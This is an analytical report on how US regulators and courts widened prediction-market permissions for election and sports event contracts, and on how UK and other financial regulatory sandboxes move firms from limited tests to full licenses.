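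Cobb replied that trading a contract can never be war, terrorism or assassination, so for those subjects "involve" must refer to the event. She saw no reason to read the word differently for gaming and unlawful activity. She thought sporting events could count as gaming under her definition, since people play them for prizes, but an election is neither a game nor illegal. She observed that many states outlaw bets on uncertain events in general, so the CFTC's reading would let it review nearly any event contract. This would in effect restore the across-the-board review that Congress had ended in 2000.

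The judge did not consider whether election contracts are contrary to the public interest, because the commission could ask that question only after showing that the contracts involved a listed activity. The commission's findings on hedging and election integrity therefore did not affect the result. She also did not decide how far federal law displaces state gambling law. She noted that the commission had not tried to add elections to the list by regulation.

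The timing of the case may also have helped Kalshi. Until June 2024, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overturned the doctrine after the two sides had written their main arguments, so Cobb interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency. She found the agency's reading unworkable and might have rejected it even under *Chevron*, but the appeals court later called the question "close and difficult", and deference usually matters most in close cases.

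### The failed stay and the end of the appeal

Kalshi listed the contracts on September 12, the day Cobb published her opinion and refused to suspend her ruling. The federal appeals court in Washington paused trading after about eight hours. In its *Emergency Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Immediate Interim Relief* (2024), the CFTC complained that Kalshi had "raced to launch" before the agency could file.

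On October 2, a month before the election, the appeals court let trading resume. Judge Millett (2024), in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, wrote that the CFTC had to show that irreparable harm was likely during the appeal, regardless of the merits, and had not done so. She asked why the agency had no evidence of such harm when Iowa, PredictIt and the unlicensed site Polymarket had offered election markets for up to 36 years.

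The CFTC did have two examples. In July 2017 a fake poll put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan. Her contract on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to 63 that day and finished at 70. Millett found almost no detectable lasting effect, since Kid Rock never ran and Stabenow won. In 2012 a trader on an unregulated exchange bet heavily on Mitt Romney, possibly to make him look stronger, but other traders easily spotted the bet.

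These examples are indeed thin. But the record of the small markets was also weak evidence that large ones are safe, since Kalshi would let some traders invest up to $100 million in a contract, a difference Millett pointed out. Still, at any time since 1992 the agency could have studied the markets it had permitted. It did not, so it went to court with almost no evidence, and the rules for a stay put the burden of proof on it.

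Millett left the agency free to apply again if, for example, campaigns urged supporters to buy contracts or foreign traders got around Kalshi's restrictions. She also noted that the agency could still ban election contracts by regulation. The CFTC proposed a broad rule on event contracts in 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026.

No appeals court decided the merits. After Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the CFTC's new leadership asked to drop the appeal, and the court dismissed it on May 7, 2025. In its 2026 proposal, the agency went further and described the reasoning of the 2012 Nadex order as mistaken, in particular its revival of the economic purpose test. Nadex, the exchange the CFTC had refused in 2012, certified a contract on party control for listing from November 7, 2025, almost 14 years after its first attempt (Nadex, 2025).

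### Legal design, a lawsuit and a new administration

The license may have widened because exchanges could list contracts on anything outside a few named subjects, and each new contract made the next refusal harder to justify. Kalshi already offered contracts on government shutdowns, Senate confirmations and the Oscars. Cobb remarked that the CFTC had never reviewed the Oscars contracts, although the awards are plainly a contest. Millett noted that contracts on shutdowns and legislation also lacked reliable benchmarks, and that the agency had not shown election contracts to be more open to abuse. This resembles the mechanism Volokh describes, in which a distinction that once seemed sound gets harder to defend as similar cases accumulate.

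The design of the law clearly mattered. Under the rules before 2000, Kalshi would have had to prove that its contracts served the public interest, and a court would have had to examine the commission's finding that they did not. Under the 2010 provision, Cobb ruled without examining that finding.

But the same design was in place when the CFTC refused Nadex, and that refusal held for 12 years. The difference in 2023 was that an exchange was prepared to fight. Nadex had withdrawn its rule changes, and another exchange, ErisX, had withdrawn a set of football contracts in March 2021, one day before the CFTC's deadline. Kalshi applied, revised its contracts, applied again and sued. It probably had more reason to, since its business was event contracts. If Nadex had sued in 2012, the court would have applied the same statute but owed the agency more deference.

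The new administration seems to explain less of the widening than people might assume, because the courts ruled against the CFTC and Kalshi's contracts went back on sale before it arrived, while Behnam was still chairman. The change of leadership mattered afterward, when the CFTC dropped its appeal. The appeals court regarded the case as close and might well have restored the 2023 order, which would have narrowed the license again. Without a ruling on the appeal, the main authority on the question is a district court opinion that other judges do not have to follow.

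On this evidence, the reform of 2000 made widening possible and easy, Kalshi's lawsuit made it happen, and the new leadership made it much harder to undo. To keep election contracts off licensed exchanges, the CFTC needed a majority willing to act on every new filing and a legal argument that would survive every lawsuit, while the exchanges needed to win only once. A future commission could still try to designate elections as a "similar activity" by regulation, since neither court ruled that out. But it would be taking away a product that several exchanges sell, which is much harder than the task its predecessors faced in 2012.

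## Sports contracts: listed first, regulated afterward

Election contracts reached licensed exchanges only after two refusals and a lawsuit. Sports contracts had a weaker legal case, since the sponsor of the 2010 provision on event contracts had cited Super Bowl contracts as an example of what it would stop. They still reached the public because exchanges certified them as lawful and the CFTC did not act.

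### From ErisX to Kalshi

In December 2020 the licensed exchange ErisX proposed contracts on professional football games and limited them to commercial parties. A sportsbook that has taken far more bets on one team than on the other could use such a contract to hedge against the heavy loss it would take if that team won. The CFTC opened a 90-day review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts in March 2021, one day before the review expired.

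The commissioners therefore never ruled on whether football counts as gaming, and the next exchange had no precedent either way. The episode was still discouraging, since even a product closed to the general public had not been approved.

Almost four years later, in January 2025, Kalshi and Crypto.com began offering sports contracts to the public by certifying them, O'Boyle (2025) reported in *CFTC*. Crypto.com's exchange is the former Nadex, whose election contracts the CFTC had refused in 2012. Kalshi kept adding new kinds of sports contract, including parlays, which pay only if several results all occur. The CFTC had not approved any of these contracts, because certified contracts did not require its approval.

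ErisX sought a narrow permission for sports contracts and did not get it. Kalshi and Crypto.com later listed sports contracts on broader terms, and the CFTC did not block them. The law had not changed in between, but four of the five commissioners left during 2025, and the one who remained, acting chair Caroline Pham, had already opposed the review of Kalshi's election contracts. Kalshi had also just beaten the agency in court, which must have made another refusal look riskier.

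The CFTC first addressed sports contracts directly on September 30, 2025, almost nine months after they appeared. In a letter to exchanges and brokers, staff wrote that the Commission had not decided whether the contracts involved a prohibited activity. They told firms to prepare in case state action or lawsuits ended customers' positions, and to keep customers informed of the risk. In a footnote, they quoted an earlier statement that the agency should prevent contracts that "exist predominantly to enable gambling". Firms could read the letter as a warning, but it did not stop any exchange from listing contracts.

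### How large the market became

The CFTC put trading on all registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025, which it described as a small share of the futures markets it oversees, with their notional value of around $31 trillion. That comparison makes event contracts look smaller than they are. Notional value counts the full value of what a futures contract covers, but futures traders usually put up only a fraction of that amount, while buyers of event contracts typically pay in full.

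In December 2025, sports contracts drew about $6 billion from 1.55 million customer accounts, and combination contracts drew another $545 million, according to figures from the CFTC's final rule quoted by Gayed (2026) in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The most recent figure comes from an analyst at the bank Macquarie, who counted $30.8 billion of consumer volume in November 2026, more than the CFTC had counted for all of 2025 (Sieroty, 2026, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*).

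| Origin of the figure | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC, June 2026 proposal | 2025 | Over $25 billion | Trading on all CFTC-registered prediction markets |
| CFTC final rule, quoted by Gayed | December 2025 | About $6 billion | Sports contracts |
| Macquarie, reported by Sieroty | November 2026 | $30.8 billion | Consumer volume across the industry |
| Macquarie, reported by Sieroty | November 2026 | $18.8 billion | Sports contracts across the industry |
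| Macquarie, reported by Sieroty | November 2026 | About $18.1 billion | Money staked with US online sportsbooks |

The CFTC's total covers registered exchanges, while Macquarie's is an analyst's estimate of what consumers traded. Comparing Macquarie's figures over time is safer than comparing across sources, because Macquarie presumably uses one method. Its figures show consumer volume up 475 percent in a year, which implies about $5.4 billion in November 2025.

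The comparison with sportsbooks is even less exact. Sportsbooks report the amount staked, and most bets stay in place until the game ends. A trader can buy a contract, sell it at half-time and buy another, and each trade adds to volume. Some counts also value a one-dollar contract bought for 40 cents at the full dollar. Sports contracts may therefore not have overtaken online sportsbooks in November, even though their reported volume was higher. But even if the true figure were half the reported one, a product that no regulator had approved would have become a serious rival to a licensed industry in less than two years.

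Sports also seem to have brought in customers for everything else. Their share of Kalshi's volume fell from 91 percent at the start of 2026 to 61 percent in October and 58 percent in November. Sports trading across the industry still rose 16 percent from October to November, but trading on other subjects grew faster. Macquarie's growth rates imply that non-sports trading across the industry rose from roughly half a billion dollars in November 2025 to $12 billion a year later. The midterm elections probably explain some of that increase, but not all of it.

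### Polymarket, brokers and the established bookmakers

A company can get a wide permission by buying a business that holds one, as Polymarket did. In 2022 the CFTC penalized Polymarket for serving Americans without a license, and Polymarket closed its main market to them. In 2025 it bought a small exchange that the CFTC had just licensed. By the end of that September it had certified its own sports contracts, before its American site opened. In March 2026 Major League Baseball made Polymarket its exclusive prediction-market partner and signed an agreement with the CFTC on protecting the integrity of games, according to *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (Kalbag, Hinkle and colleagues, 2026).

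Kalbag and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Dechert, also describe a less visible widening. The CFTC had originally required some event-contract exchanges to deal with customers directly, without brokers, because it doubted that the brokers' surveillance was adequate. In the year to March 2026, staff removed that condition for several exchanges. This greatly increased the number of potential users, since a broker such as Robinhood can offer contracts to millions of existing customers. It also allowed investment funds to trade through brokers, which matters because the law on where funds keep their assets can prevent them from trading directly.

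Established bookmakers still have some reasons to oppose sports contracts, but an incumbent has less reason to want the pathway closed once it can obtain the same permission as a newcomer. DraftKings, a large sportsbook, now runs a prediction market that took $872 million of November's volume. Kalshi's share of the industry fell from 69 percent in August to 65 percent in November.

Perpetual futures, which track a price and never expire, are also in dispute. The futures exchange group CME and the CFTC are in court over them. According to a report that appeared beside CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), an outside group has filed its second brief in the case.

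### Three attempts to redraw the line

The CFTC made its first attempt in June 2024, before the sports contracts were listed, when it proposed a rule under Rostin Behnam. The rule defined gaming and would have treated event contracts on any subject on Congress's list, as a class, as contrary to the public interest, so the agency would no longer have had to examine them one at a time. Had the CFTC finished the rule that year, Kalshi and Crypto.com would have needed to defeat it in court before listing contracts on football games. But it was still a proposal when the administration changed, so it was not binding.

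Michael Selig became chairman on December 22, 2025, according to his *Opening Statement* (2026) to a House committee. On February 4, 2026, the agency withdrew its 2024 proposal, and staff withdrew the September letter. The formal notice, *Event Contracts; Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Action* (CFTC, 2026), left room for a new proposal. In the CFTC (2026) announcement, Selig called the 2024 proposal a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning that the agency had tried to judge whether a product was worthwhile instead of whether its market was honest. He has a point about the general design of the law since 2000, but for gaming and the other listed subjects, Congress told the agency to consider the public interest, which is a judgment about merit.

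The new approach came in steps. On March 12, the CFTC asked for comments in *Prediction Markets* (2026), an advance notice that comes before a proposed rule. The same day, its staff sent exchanges an advisory encouraging them to work with sports leagues on contracts at high risk of manipulation. Kalbag and colleagues found the advisory's tone much friendlier than the withdrawn letter's. The CFTC proposed a rule on June 10 and issued the final rule on December 4.

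The CFTC had to change its legal position. One of its lawyers had told a federal appeals court that sports contracts did not involve gaming, a word he limited to casino-type games. The June proposal defined gaming to include sports but not awards such as the Oscars, and InGame noted that this might allow virtually all the same contracts. But if sports were not gaming, the CFTC could not use the 2010 provision against even the worst sports contract. By calling them gaming, it kept the power to refuse some while expecting to allow most.

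According to Gayed, the final rule also specifies that a contract "involves" a listed activity only if its payout depends on something that happens in that activity. Trading the contract therefore doesn't count, which is close to Judge Cobb's reading in the election case. This definition should also mean that a contract on a football game doesn't involve "unlawful activity" even where a state bans sports betting, because playing football is legal.

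If a contract involves a listed activity, the agency then decides whether it is contrary to the public interest. Under the June proposal, the agency would consider how useful the prices are as information, threats to the integrity of the market, and the exchange's ability to police the contract. The agency addressed most consumer questions in a separate proposal, published on December 3, 2026, which would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds and payment by credit card. By then, customers had been trading sports contracts for 23 months.

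### Which sports contracts the final rule allows

Sieroty reported that William Havemann, a lawyer for Kalshi, summarized the rule's treatment of sports in a letter to a federal appeals court. Havemann has an interest in stressing what the rule allows, but he quoted its wording on both what it allows and what it does not.

Under the rule, contracts on the "aggregated outcomes" of professional or college sports events, such as who wins, would probably be allowed. The result must be objective and verifiable, and the exchange must monitor trading, ban certain people from it, and coordinate with the sport's governing body. The rule treats such contracts as unlikely to be contrary to the public interest, which falls short of approving them.

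The rule bars contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, a single action by a particular player, fights, and school sports. One person can bring about most of these, often without affecting the result of the game, so the contracts are vulnerable to bribes and inside tips. A pitcher can easily throw one bad ball on purpose, but losing a championship on purpose takes more people and is harder to hide. The rule also bars contracts on games of chance such as slot machines and table games. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* notes that the June proposal treated poker separately, since skill matters over many rounds.

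This line seems sensible as a protection against cheating. The agency had some experience to draw on, including two insider-trading cases it brought over event contracts on a licensed exchange. The line does much less to protect customers from losing more than they can afford, because a simple bet on the winner can cause such losses as easily as any other bet.

The final rule therefore narrowed the permission by removing some contracts, but widened it by putting the rest on a firmer legal basis than an unopposed certification. Selig called the result a "durable, transparent framework". It is more durable than a staff letter, because a later commission that wanted to change it would have to propose a new rule, take comments and defend the change in court. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so in February 2027 at the earliest, more than two years after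 the first contracts.

### Why a review does not stop trading

The 2011 rule told the CFTC to ask exchanges to pause trading during a review, but an exchange could refuse. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) noted that under the June proposal, contracts could still trade before the agency found them contrary to the public interest. CoinLab reports that under the final rule, a review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last up to 90 days.

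An exchange could therefore trade a contract for about 100 days before the agency had to decide. That is about 14 weeks of trading, compared with 18 weeks in the National Football League's regular season. A contract on a single game would have paid out long before the decision, so a refusal would affect only later contracts of the same kind. By then, customers and brokers would be used to the product, and the exchange would have kept its fees.

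Under the June proposal, a review counts as concluded if the Commission issues no adverse order by the deadline, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Exchanges would no longer risk an open-ended review like that of Kalshi's election contracts in 2022, but an understaffed agency would allow contracts by missing deadlines.

One part of the June proposal would make narrowing easier. According to DeFi Rate, it would let the director of the CFTC's market oversight division start a review without the support of a majority of commissioners, which the agency needed to review Kalshi's contracts in 2023. Refusing a contract would still require a decision by the Commission.

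### The states and the tribes

States acted against sports contracts in 2025 while the CFTC stayed silent. By October, Kalshi was in litigation with Nevada, New Jersey, Maryland and Massachusetts, whose officials regarded its contracts as unlicensed sports betting. In July 2026 New York sought $36 billion in damages from the company (Rybaltowski, 2026, *Prediction market roundup*). That is more than the CFTC's figure for trading on every registered prediction market in 2025. The claim may never yield anything near that sum, but it shows how a state might punish an exchange for past trading, which the CFTC has never tried to do with sports contracts.

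The central dispute is whether federal law displaces state gambling law. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures and swaps on licensed exchanges. The Act defines swaps to include contracts that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Championship games have such consequences for hotels, broadcasters and sponsors, so the exchanges and the CFTC say the definition covers contracts on them. The CFTC adds that Congress excluded onions and box-office receipts by name and could have done the same for sports.

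The exchanges have another good argument. Under the 2010 provision, the CFTC "may" prohibit event contracts that involve gaming, which would make little sense if such contracts fell outside the agency's jurisdiction or if the law already banned them all. The exchanges also distinguish themselves from bookmakers, who set the odds and bet against their customers, because traders on an exchange set the price among themselves.

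The states can reply that customers are doing the same thing on an exchange as at a sportsbook, putting money on a team. In most states that allow sports betting, a bookmaker needs a state license and pays special taxes, while the exchanges have operated nationwide without either. Congress also seems unlikely to have legalized sports betting everywhere through a definition it passed in 2010, when another federal law still barred most states from permitting it. In July 2026, 44 states, led by the Ohio Attorney General (2026), told the CFTC that it lacked authority for its proposed rule and that the rule was arbitrary as written.

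The federal appeals courts have split. Earlier in 2026 the Third Circuit blocked New Jersey from treating Kalshi's sports contracts as unlicensed bets, reasoning that Congress had created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state regulation. On August 28 the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and California, held that the contracts are sports bets, not swaps, and that Kalshi had not shown that federal law overrides Nevada's gambling laws, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026). It sent the question of election contracts back to the trial court.

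The same court ruled for two Californian tribes in September. The Blue Lake Rancheria and the Chicken Ranch Rancheria argued that Kalshi was offering gambling on their land in breach of the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act, the federal law on tribal gambling. The judges found that the tribes would probably succeed and that the commodities law did not displace the gaming law. The state cases involve a conflict between federal and state law, in which federal law often prevails. Here two federal laws conflict, so a claim that Congress wanted one national rule does not show which of them should give way.

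### Rules written during the lawsuits

Some of the CFTC's rules address weaknesses in its court cases. If a contract on a football game is a swap because the game has economic consequences, then an ordinary bet on the same game looks like a swap too, and every sportsbook may be breaking federal law. In October 2026 the agency excluded bets with licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition of a swap, effective October 19 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*). A companion proposal would add event contracts to the definition (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Together they would make the legal treatment of a bet depend on who offers it, a distinction that is convenient for regulators but hard to derive from the statute's text.

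The December rule has a similar role in the Ninth Circuit case. Havemann told the judges that their decision relied heavily on the 2011 rule, which they had read as a ban on all gaming contracts. They had written that this reading would apply until the CFTC amended the rule. Havemann therefore called the question "moot" and asked the court to keep its decision from taking effect while Kalshi goes to the Supreme Court.

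He is probably right about the 2011 rule. But the court also held, based on the statute, that sports contracts are not swaps. The CFTC's October proposal targets that holding, but courts no longer owe the agency deference. The proposal may carry more weight if judges conclude that Congress left the definition to the agency. Even then, they may be wary of a definition that an agency wrote during the lawsuit it affects.

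### The Supreme Court

On September 2, 2026, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear its case, NPR reported in *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). In October, Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the justices to take it, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). So did the Cabazon Band, whose 1987 Supreme Court victory led Congress to pass the tribal gaming law, and the National Football League, which had criticized the CFTC's draft on integrity in July. Kalshi was preparing its own petition against the Ninth Circuit's decision in December.

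A ruling for the exchanges would leave only the CFTC and Congress able to narrow the permission. A ruling for the states would probably not end sports contracts everywhere, because each state could decide for itself, and many already license sports betting. In each state, exchanges would have to seek a license or leave. Kalshi has argued that an exchange cannot operate state by state, because federal rules require it to give traders impartial access wherever they live. The argument is weaker for brokers, which do not have that duty. In October 2025, Robinhood, a broker, was withholding sports contracts from customers in Maryland while selling them in other states.

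## Fintech sandboxes: from a limited test to a full license

American exchanges put sports contracts on sale by certifying that they were lawful, but a British start-up with a new financial product generally needs authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) before it can serve customers. The FCA regulates how financial firms behave. To be authorized, the start-up must show that it has enough money, suitable managers and working controls, yet investors are often reluctant to pay for these until it has authorization.

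In 2016 the FCA tried to break this circle by opening the first regulatory sandbox. More than 95 other regulators have since copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*.

### Getting in

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* requires an applicant to show that its product falls within financial regulation, is genuinely new, would benefit consumers and needs a supervised test, and that the firm is ready to run one. Staff take two or three weeks to screen out weak applications, and firms rejected at this stage get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal. A panel of senior officials decides on the rest, usually within another 8 to 12 weeks. The FCA now considers some products that once looked new, such as peer-to-peer lending and "buy now, pay later" credit, too conventional unless the applicant offers something clearly different.

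Acceptance into the sandbox doesn't allow a firm to carry on a regulated activity. A firm without a license must apply separately for restricted authorization, which covers only the agreed test. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) explains that these firms must meet the same minimum conditions as any other applicant, but officials assess them in proportion to the planned test. The FCA then writes legally binding limits into the permission, such as the number or type of customers. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the restrictions also limit each firm to the volumes in its testing plan. A test normally lasts about six months.

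The FCA can also waive a rule, give guidance to a single firm, or issue a letter promising no enforcement action, much as CFTC staff did for Iowa. It has most often used restricted authorization, which is an early version of the license the firm eventually wants. Iowa's letter, by contrast, led to no further decision.

Every firm must have a plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA adds other safeguards to suit the product. When firms tested sending money abroad through digital currencies, the FCA often required them to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One property company promised customers an interest-free loan of 95 percent of their home's value if it failed to sell the home within 90 days, so the FCA required it to hold extra capital. Firms testing automated financial advice usually had to have a qualified adviser check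 the results.

These conditions made the sandbox unsuitable for some businesses. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the initial requirements for insurers, even for a small test, and had to work with an established insurer. Firms planning to run trading venues had similar trouble. Other firms could not open a bank account, a problem that regulatory permission could not fix.

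### Getting out

After the test, the firm has three months to send the FCA a final report. If it holds restricted authorization, it must also apply to have the limits on its permission removed. Unlike an American exchange, the firm can't grow until it applies and the regulator agrees. It also has to report its results before it expands, the reverse of the order in accelerated drug approval.

Laka, a bicycle insurer, bills customers at the end of each month based on the group's claims, so they cannot know the price beforehand. During the test, Laka capped the monthly charge. The FCA later authorized the company without restrictions, and it now sells the product on a larger scale.

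About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business model significantly before a wider launch. One firm in the first two cohorts used its exit plan to close its test because too few customers wanted the product. Nine others never started testing, some because they could not secure a partner they needed.

### How many firms get through

The FCA (2026) released yearly figures in response to a freedom-of-information request. It accepted firms into its sandbox in cohorts until 2021 and has taken applications year-round since.

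| Period | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The numbers for 2022 and 2023 may be low partly because the FCA lists a firm as accepted only once testing begins, and some applications were still pending when it compiled the figures. Its counts also vary between documents. For the first two cohorts, it reported 50 accepted firms in 2017 and 55 in 2026.

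Not all firms accepted into a sandbox test their products. In the 2017 count, 41 of 50 firms had tested or were testing. As of April 2019, 47 firms had finished a test, 63 were testing or preparing to test, and 41 had received restricted authorization or a change to an existing permission. By the end of 2023, only 44 percent of accepted firms in wholesale finance and 25 percent of those putting investment funds on digital ledgers had tested their products.

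The FCA has been less exact about how many firms won a full license. In 2017 it wrote only that "the majority" of firms with restricted authorization had gone on to full authorization. About 90 percent of the firms that had completed a test by 2019 continued with their product immediately afterward, but that group includes large companies that already had a license and others that did not need one.

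Firms that finish their test therefore usually get wider permission, but the FCA turns away most applicants beforehand. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, it rejected 59 percent of unsuccessful applications in 2025/26 at least partly because the firm did not need its support, and 58 percent at least partly because the product was not new enough. It also gives priority to firms that can apply for authorization within three months. Because of this selection, a high success rate only partly shows what the test achieves.

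### What entry does for a firm

In the most careful study of the sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) matched the firms in the first five cohorts to a commercial database of investment deals from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. After excluding large companies and firms with missing data, they had 56 firms left.

Because the FCA chooses firms it thinks are innovative, comparing sandbox firms with other start-ups would be misleading. The researchers instead compared each firm's fundraising before and after entry with that of firms the FCA would accept later, using entries between November 2016 and April 2019. All of these firms passed the same selection, so a difference is more likely to come from entry itself. This works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Later entrants did resemble earlier ones in most respects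 the researchers could check, and the groups' fundraising did not diverge before entry.

In an average quarter, 6.1 percent of the firms raised any capital. Entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points to that share, which is the often-quoted 50 percent increase. The amount raised rose by about 15 percent, or $700,000 for an average deal. The effect was strongest in the first year and faded after about two years.

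The 15 percent figure is harder to interpret than the higher chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of quarters, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the percentage depend partly on the unit of measurement. They found similar effects with statistical models better suited to data with many zeros.

They also matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar ones that never entered, using age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's sex. The increase in capital was again about 15 percent. In early 2022, about 75 percent of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60 percent of the others. The chance that a sandbox firm received a patent in a given quarter rose from 0.8 percent before entry to 1.6 percent after, though that amounts to only a few patents.

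The survival result is weaker evidence than the funding result because survival can't be compared before and after a firm enters the sandbox. The FCA may have picked firms that were already more likely to survive. The same problem affects the FCA's own comparison, in which 76 percent of the first cohort were still active about two years later, compared with 57 percent of the applicants it had turned down.

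Entering the sandbox helped young and small firms most, and it increased investment from foreign and first-time investors more than from others. These investors know least about a firm, so the researchers concluded that the FCA's supervision reassures them. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained only about half as much, presumably because they needed less help with the rules.

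Most start-ups left the sandbox closer to a license, and a license attracts investors by itself, so the comparison cannot separate the sandbox's effect from the license's. Doing so would require following similar firms that applied for ordinary authorization at the same time. The FCA reported that sandbox firms in insurance sales and payments were authorized in about 60 percent of the usual time, but this excludes the weeks of help they received before applying.

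### Customers and the law

Cornelli and colleagues measured how well firms did, but they had no data on the firms' customers and wrote that it was too early to judge the effect on consumers or competition. A fintech lender could raise money and survive for years while treating its borrowers badly.

The FCA's evidence on customers comes mainly from the tests. In 2017 it reported that every test had kept to its standard safeguards and described some clear benefits, such as faster and cheaper transfers to South Africa. In one trial, HSBC customers who used automatic savings rules saved about 20 percent more than similar customers outside the trial. But a six-month test with a few customers is too small and too short to reveal harms that are rare or slow to appear. The sandbox has accepted automated advice for people approaching retirement, whose mistakes might take decades to show. Human advisers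 can catch obvious errors during the test, but the quality of the advice after the limits are removed matters more. Harry Armstrong of the innovation foundation Nesta told Raconteur that such programs worldwide get very little robust evaluation, including of what happens to firms afterward.

A successful test also gives the firm a wider permission without changing the rules, so the next firm with the same idea faces the same law. The FCA has sometimes turned what it learned into general guidance, and recently it has used tests to prepare new rules. In February 2026 it chose four of 20 applicants to issue stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. It wanted to see how its proposed rules worked in practice before finishing them, according to Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026). The results from these four firms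 could therefore shape the rules for all issuers.

The British government also plans to change the pathway. Under HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025), a new firm could operate for up to 18 months with limits on the type and amount of its business. The FCA would assess only whether the firm could meet the conditions for that period, so the standard of evidence would be lower than for full authorization. If the firm had not won full authorization by the end, its permission would expire and it would have to wind down. If it had applied for full authorization in good time and the FCA was late, the provisional license would be extended. A delay by the FCA would therefore neither force the firm to close nor give it a full license by default, which seems better than the CFTC's proposal to count a missed deadline as the end of a review.

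The Treasury would exclude products whose harms may appear only after the license ends, such as pension advice. This is stricter than the sandbox's own practice. The plan needs an act of Parliament, and the government was still developing it in May 2026, according to the UK government's *Consultation Response Regulatory Environment Reforms*.

### The staged route for banks

New British banks can also start with a restricted license, but for a different purpose. The license makes it easier for them to attract investors, hire staff and sign contracts with suppliers. During this stage, called mobilization, a bank appears on the official register as authorized but may hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits, according to the Bank of England. Regulators give the bank a list of work to finish, after which it applies to have the limit lifted.

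A bank with £50,000 in deposits can learn almost nothing about its customers, so it spends this stage building rather than testing. The limit works because the regulator already knows what a finished bank should look like. Investors commit money before the final decision, so they are relying on approval, but very few depositors would suffer if the bank never opened.

Revolut, which runs a popular finance app, applied for a British banking license in 2021 and received a restricted one in July 2024. Revolut (2026) announced on March 11, 2026 that the regulator had lifted the restrictions, about 20 months after granting the license. By then its existing services had 13 million British customers. In the American election and sports cases, a large number of users made a permission hard to narrow. Revolut's large number of users did not lead to a quick decision, probably because they could keep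 using their existing accounts without the banking license.

### Why American state sandboxes drew few firms

Arizona opened the first American state sandbox for financial technology in 2018. A company could test for up to two years, about four times as long as in Britain, and could normally serve no more than 10,000 customers. Several other states followed, but few firms joined.

The low interest in state sandboxes probably has more to do with what a state can offer than with the limits on the tests. A state can waive its own licensing rules, but not federal consumer law or other states' rules, so a lender that succeeded in Arizona would still need licenses elsewhere. In Britain, one regulator can take a firm from a test to a license for the whole national market. A generous first permission seems to attract little interest if it doesn't lead to a larger one, and a sandbox without applicants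 gives the regulator no evidence.

### Official endorsement and favored entrants

The American law professor Hilary Allen, a prominent critic of sandboxes, objects that admitting a firm can look like an official endorsement, and that the regulator ends up favoring the firms it admits over their competitors.

The evidence largely supports her on endorsement. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that selection may work as a stamp of approval, and the rapid rise in funding after entry fits that explanation as well as it fits their own. The FCA has written that it does not choose firms for their commercial prospects, so investors who treat acceptance as a sign of a good investment are reading too much into it. The FCA now tells firms not to apply for the endorsement, but it also advertises the finding that sandbox firms are 50 percent more likely to raise funds, which must attract some of the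 firms it wants to discourage.

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that accurate reassurance is useful because investors can't easily judge whether a new product complies with the law, and the FCA can. Whether the reassurance is accurate depends largely on whether customers and investors understand that officials have checked a limited test, not the quality of the company or the safety of the product at full scale.

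The charge of favoritism is weaker in Britain, because a firm that the FCA turns away can still apply for ordinary authorization, and established companies can use the sandbox too. By 2019, large firms had submitted 29 applications, and about half of all tests involved a partnership between a start-up and an established company. Suchitra Nair of the consultancy Deloitte told Raconteur that the sandbox had tailored the barriers to entry to the risks and volume of each test rather than lowering them. Even so, there were only 14 places for 142 applicants, and accepted firms get a case officer and quicker authorization, an advantage over rejected competitors, who cannot appeal.

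### Sandboxes for artificial intelligence

Some AI "sandboxes" grant no permission. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, which supported 23 of 132 applicants in its first round, gives firms data, software and computing power to test AI tools. Firms that want to use such tools with real customers still need whatever license the activity requires.

The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes closer to the original idea. An AI provider agrees on a plan with a national authority, then develops or tests a system under the authority's supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. If the provider follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. The authority's final report can speed up the system's ordinary assessment but does not replace it. As passed in 2024, the Act required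 every member state to have at least one sandbox running by August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main obligations and adding an EU-level sandbox from 2028.

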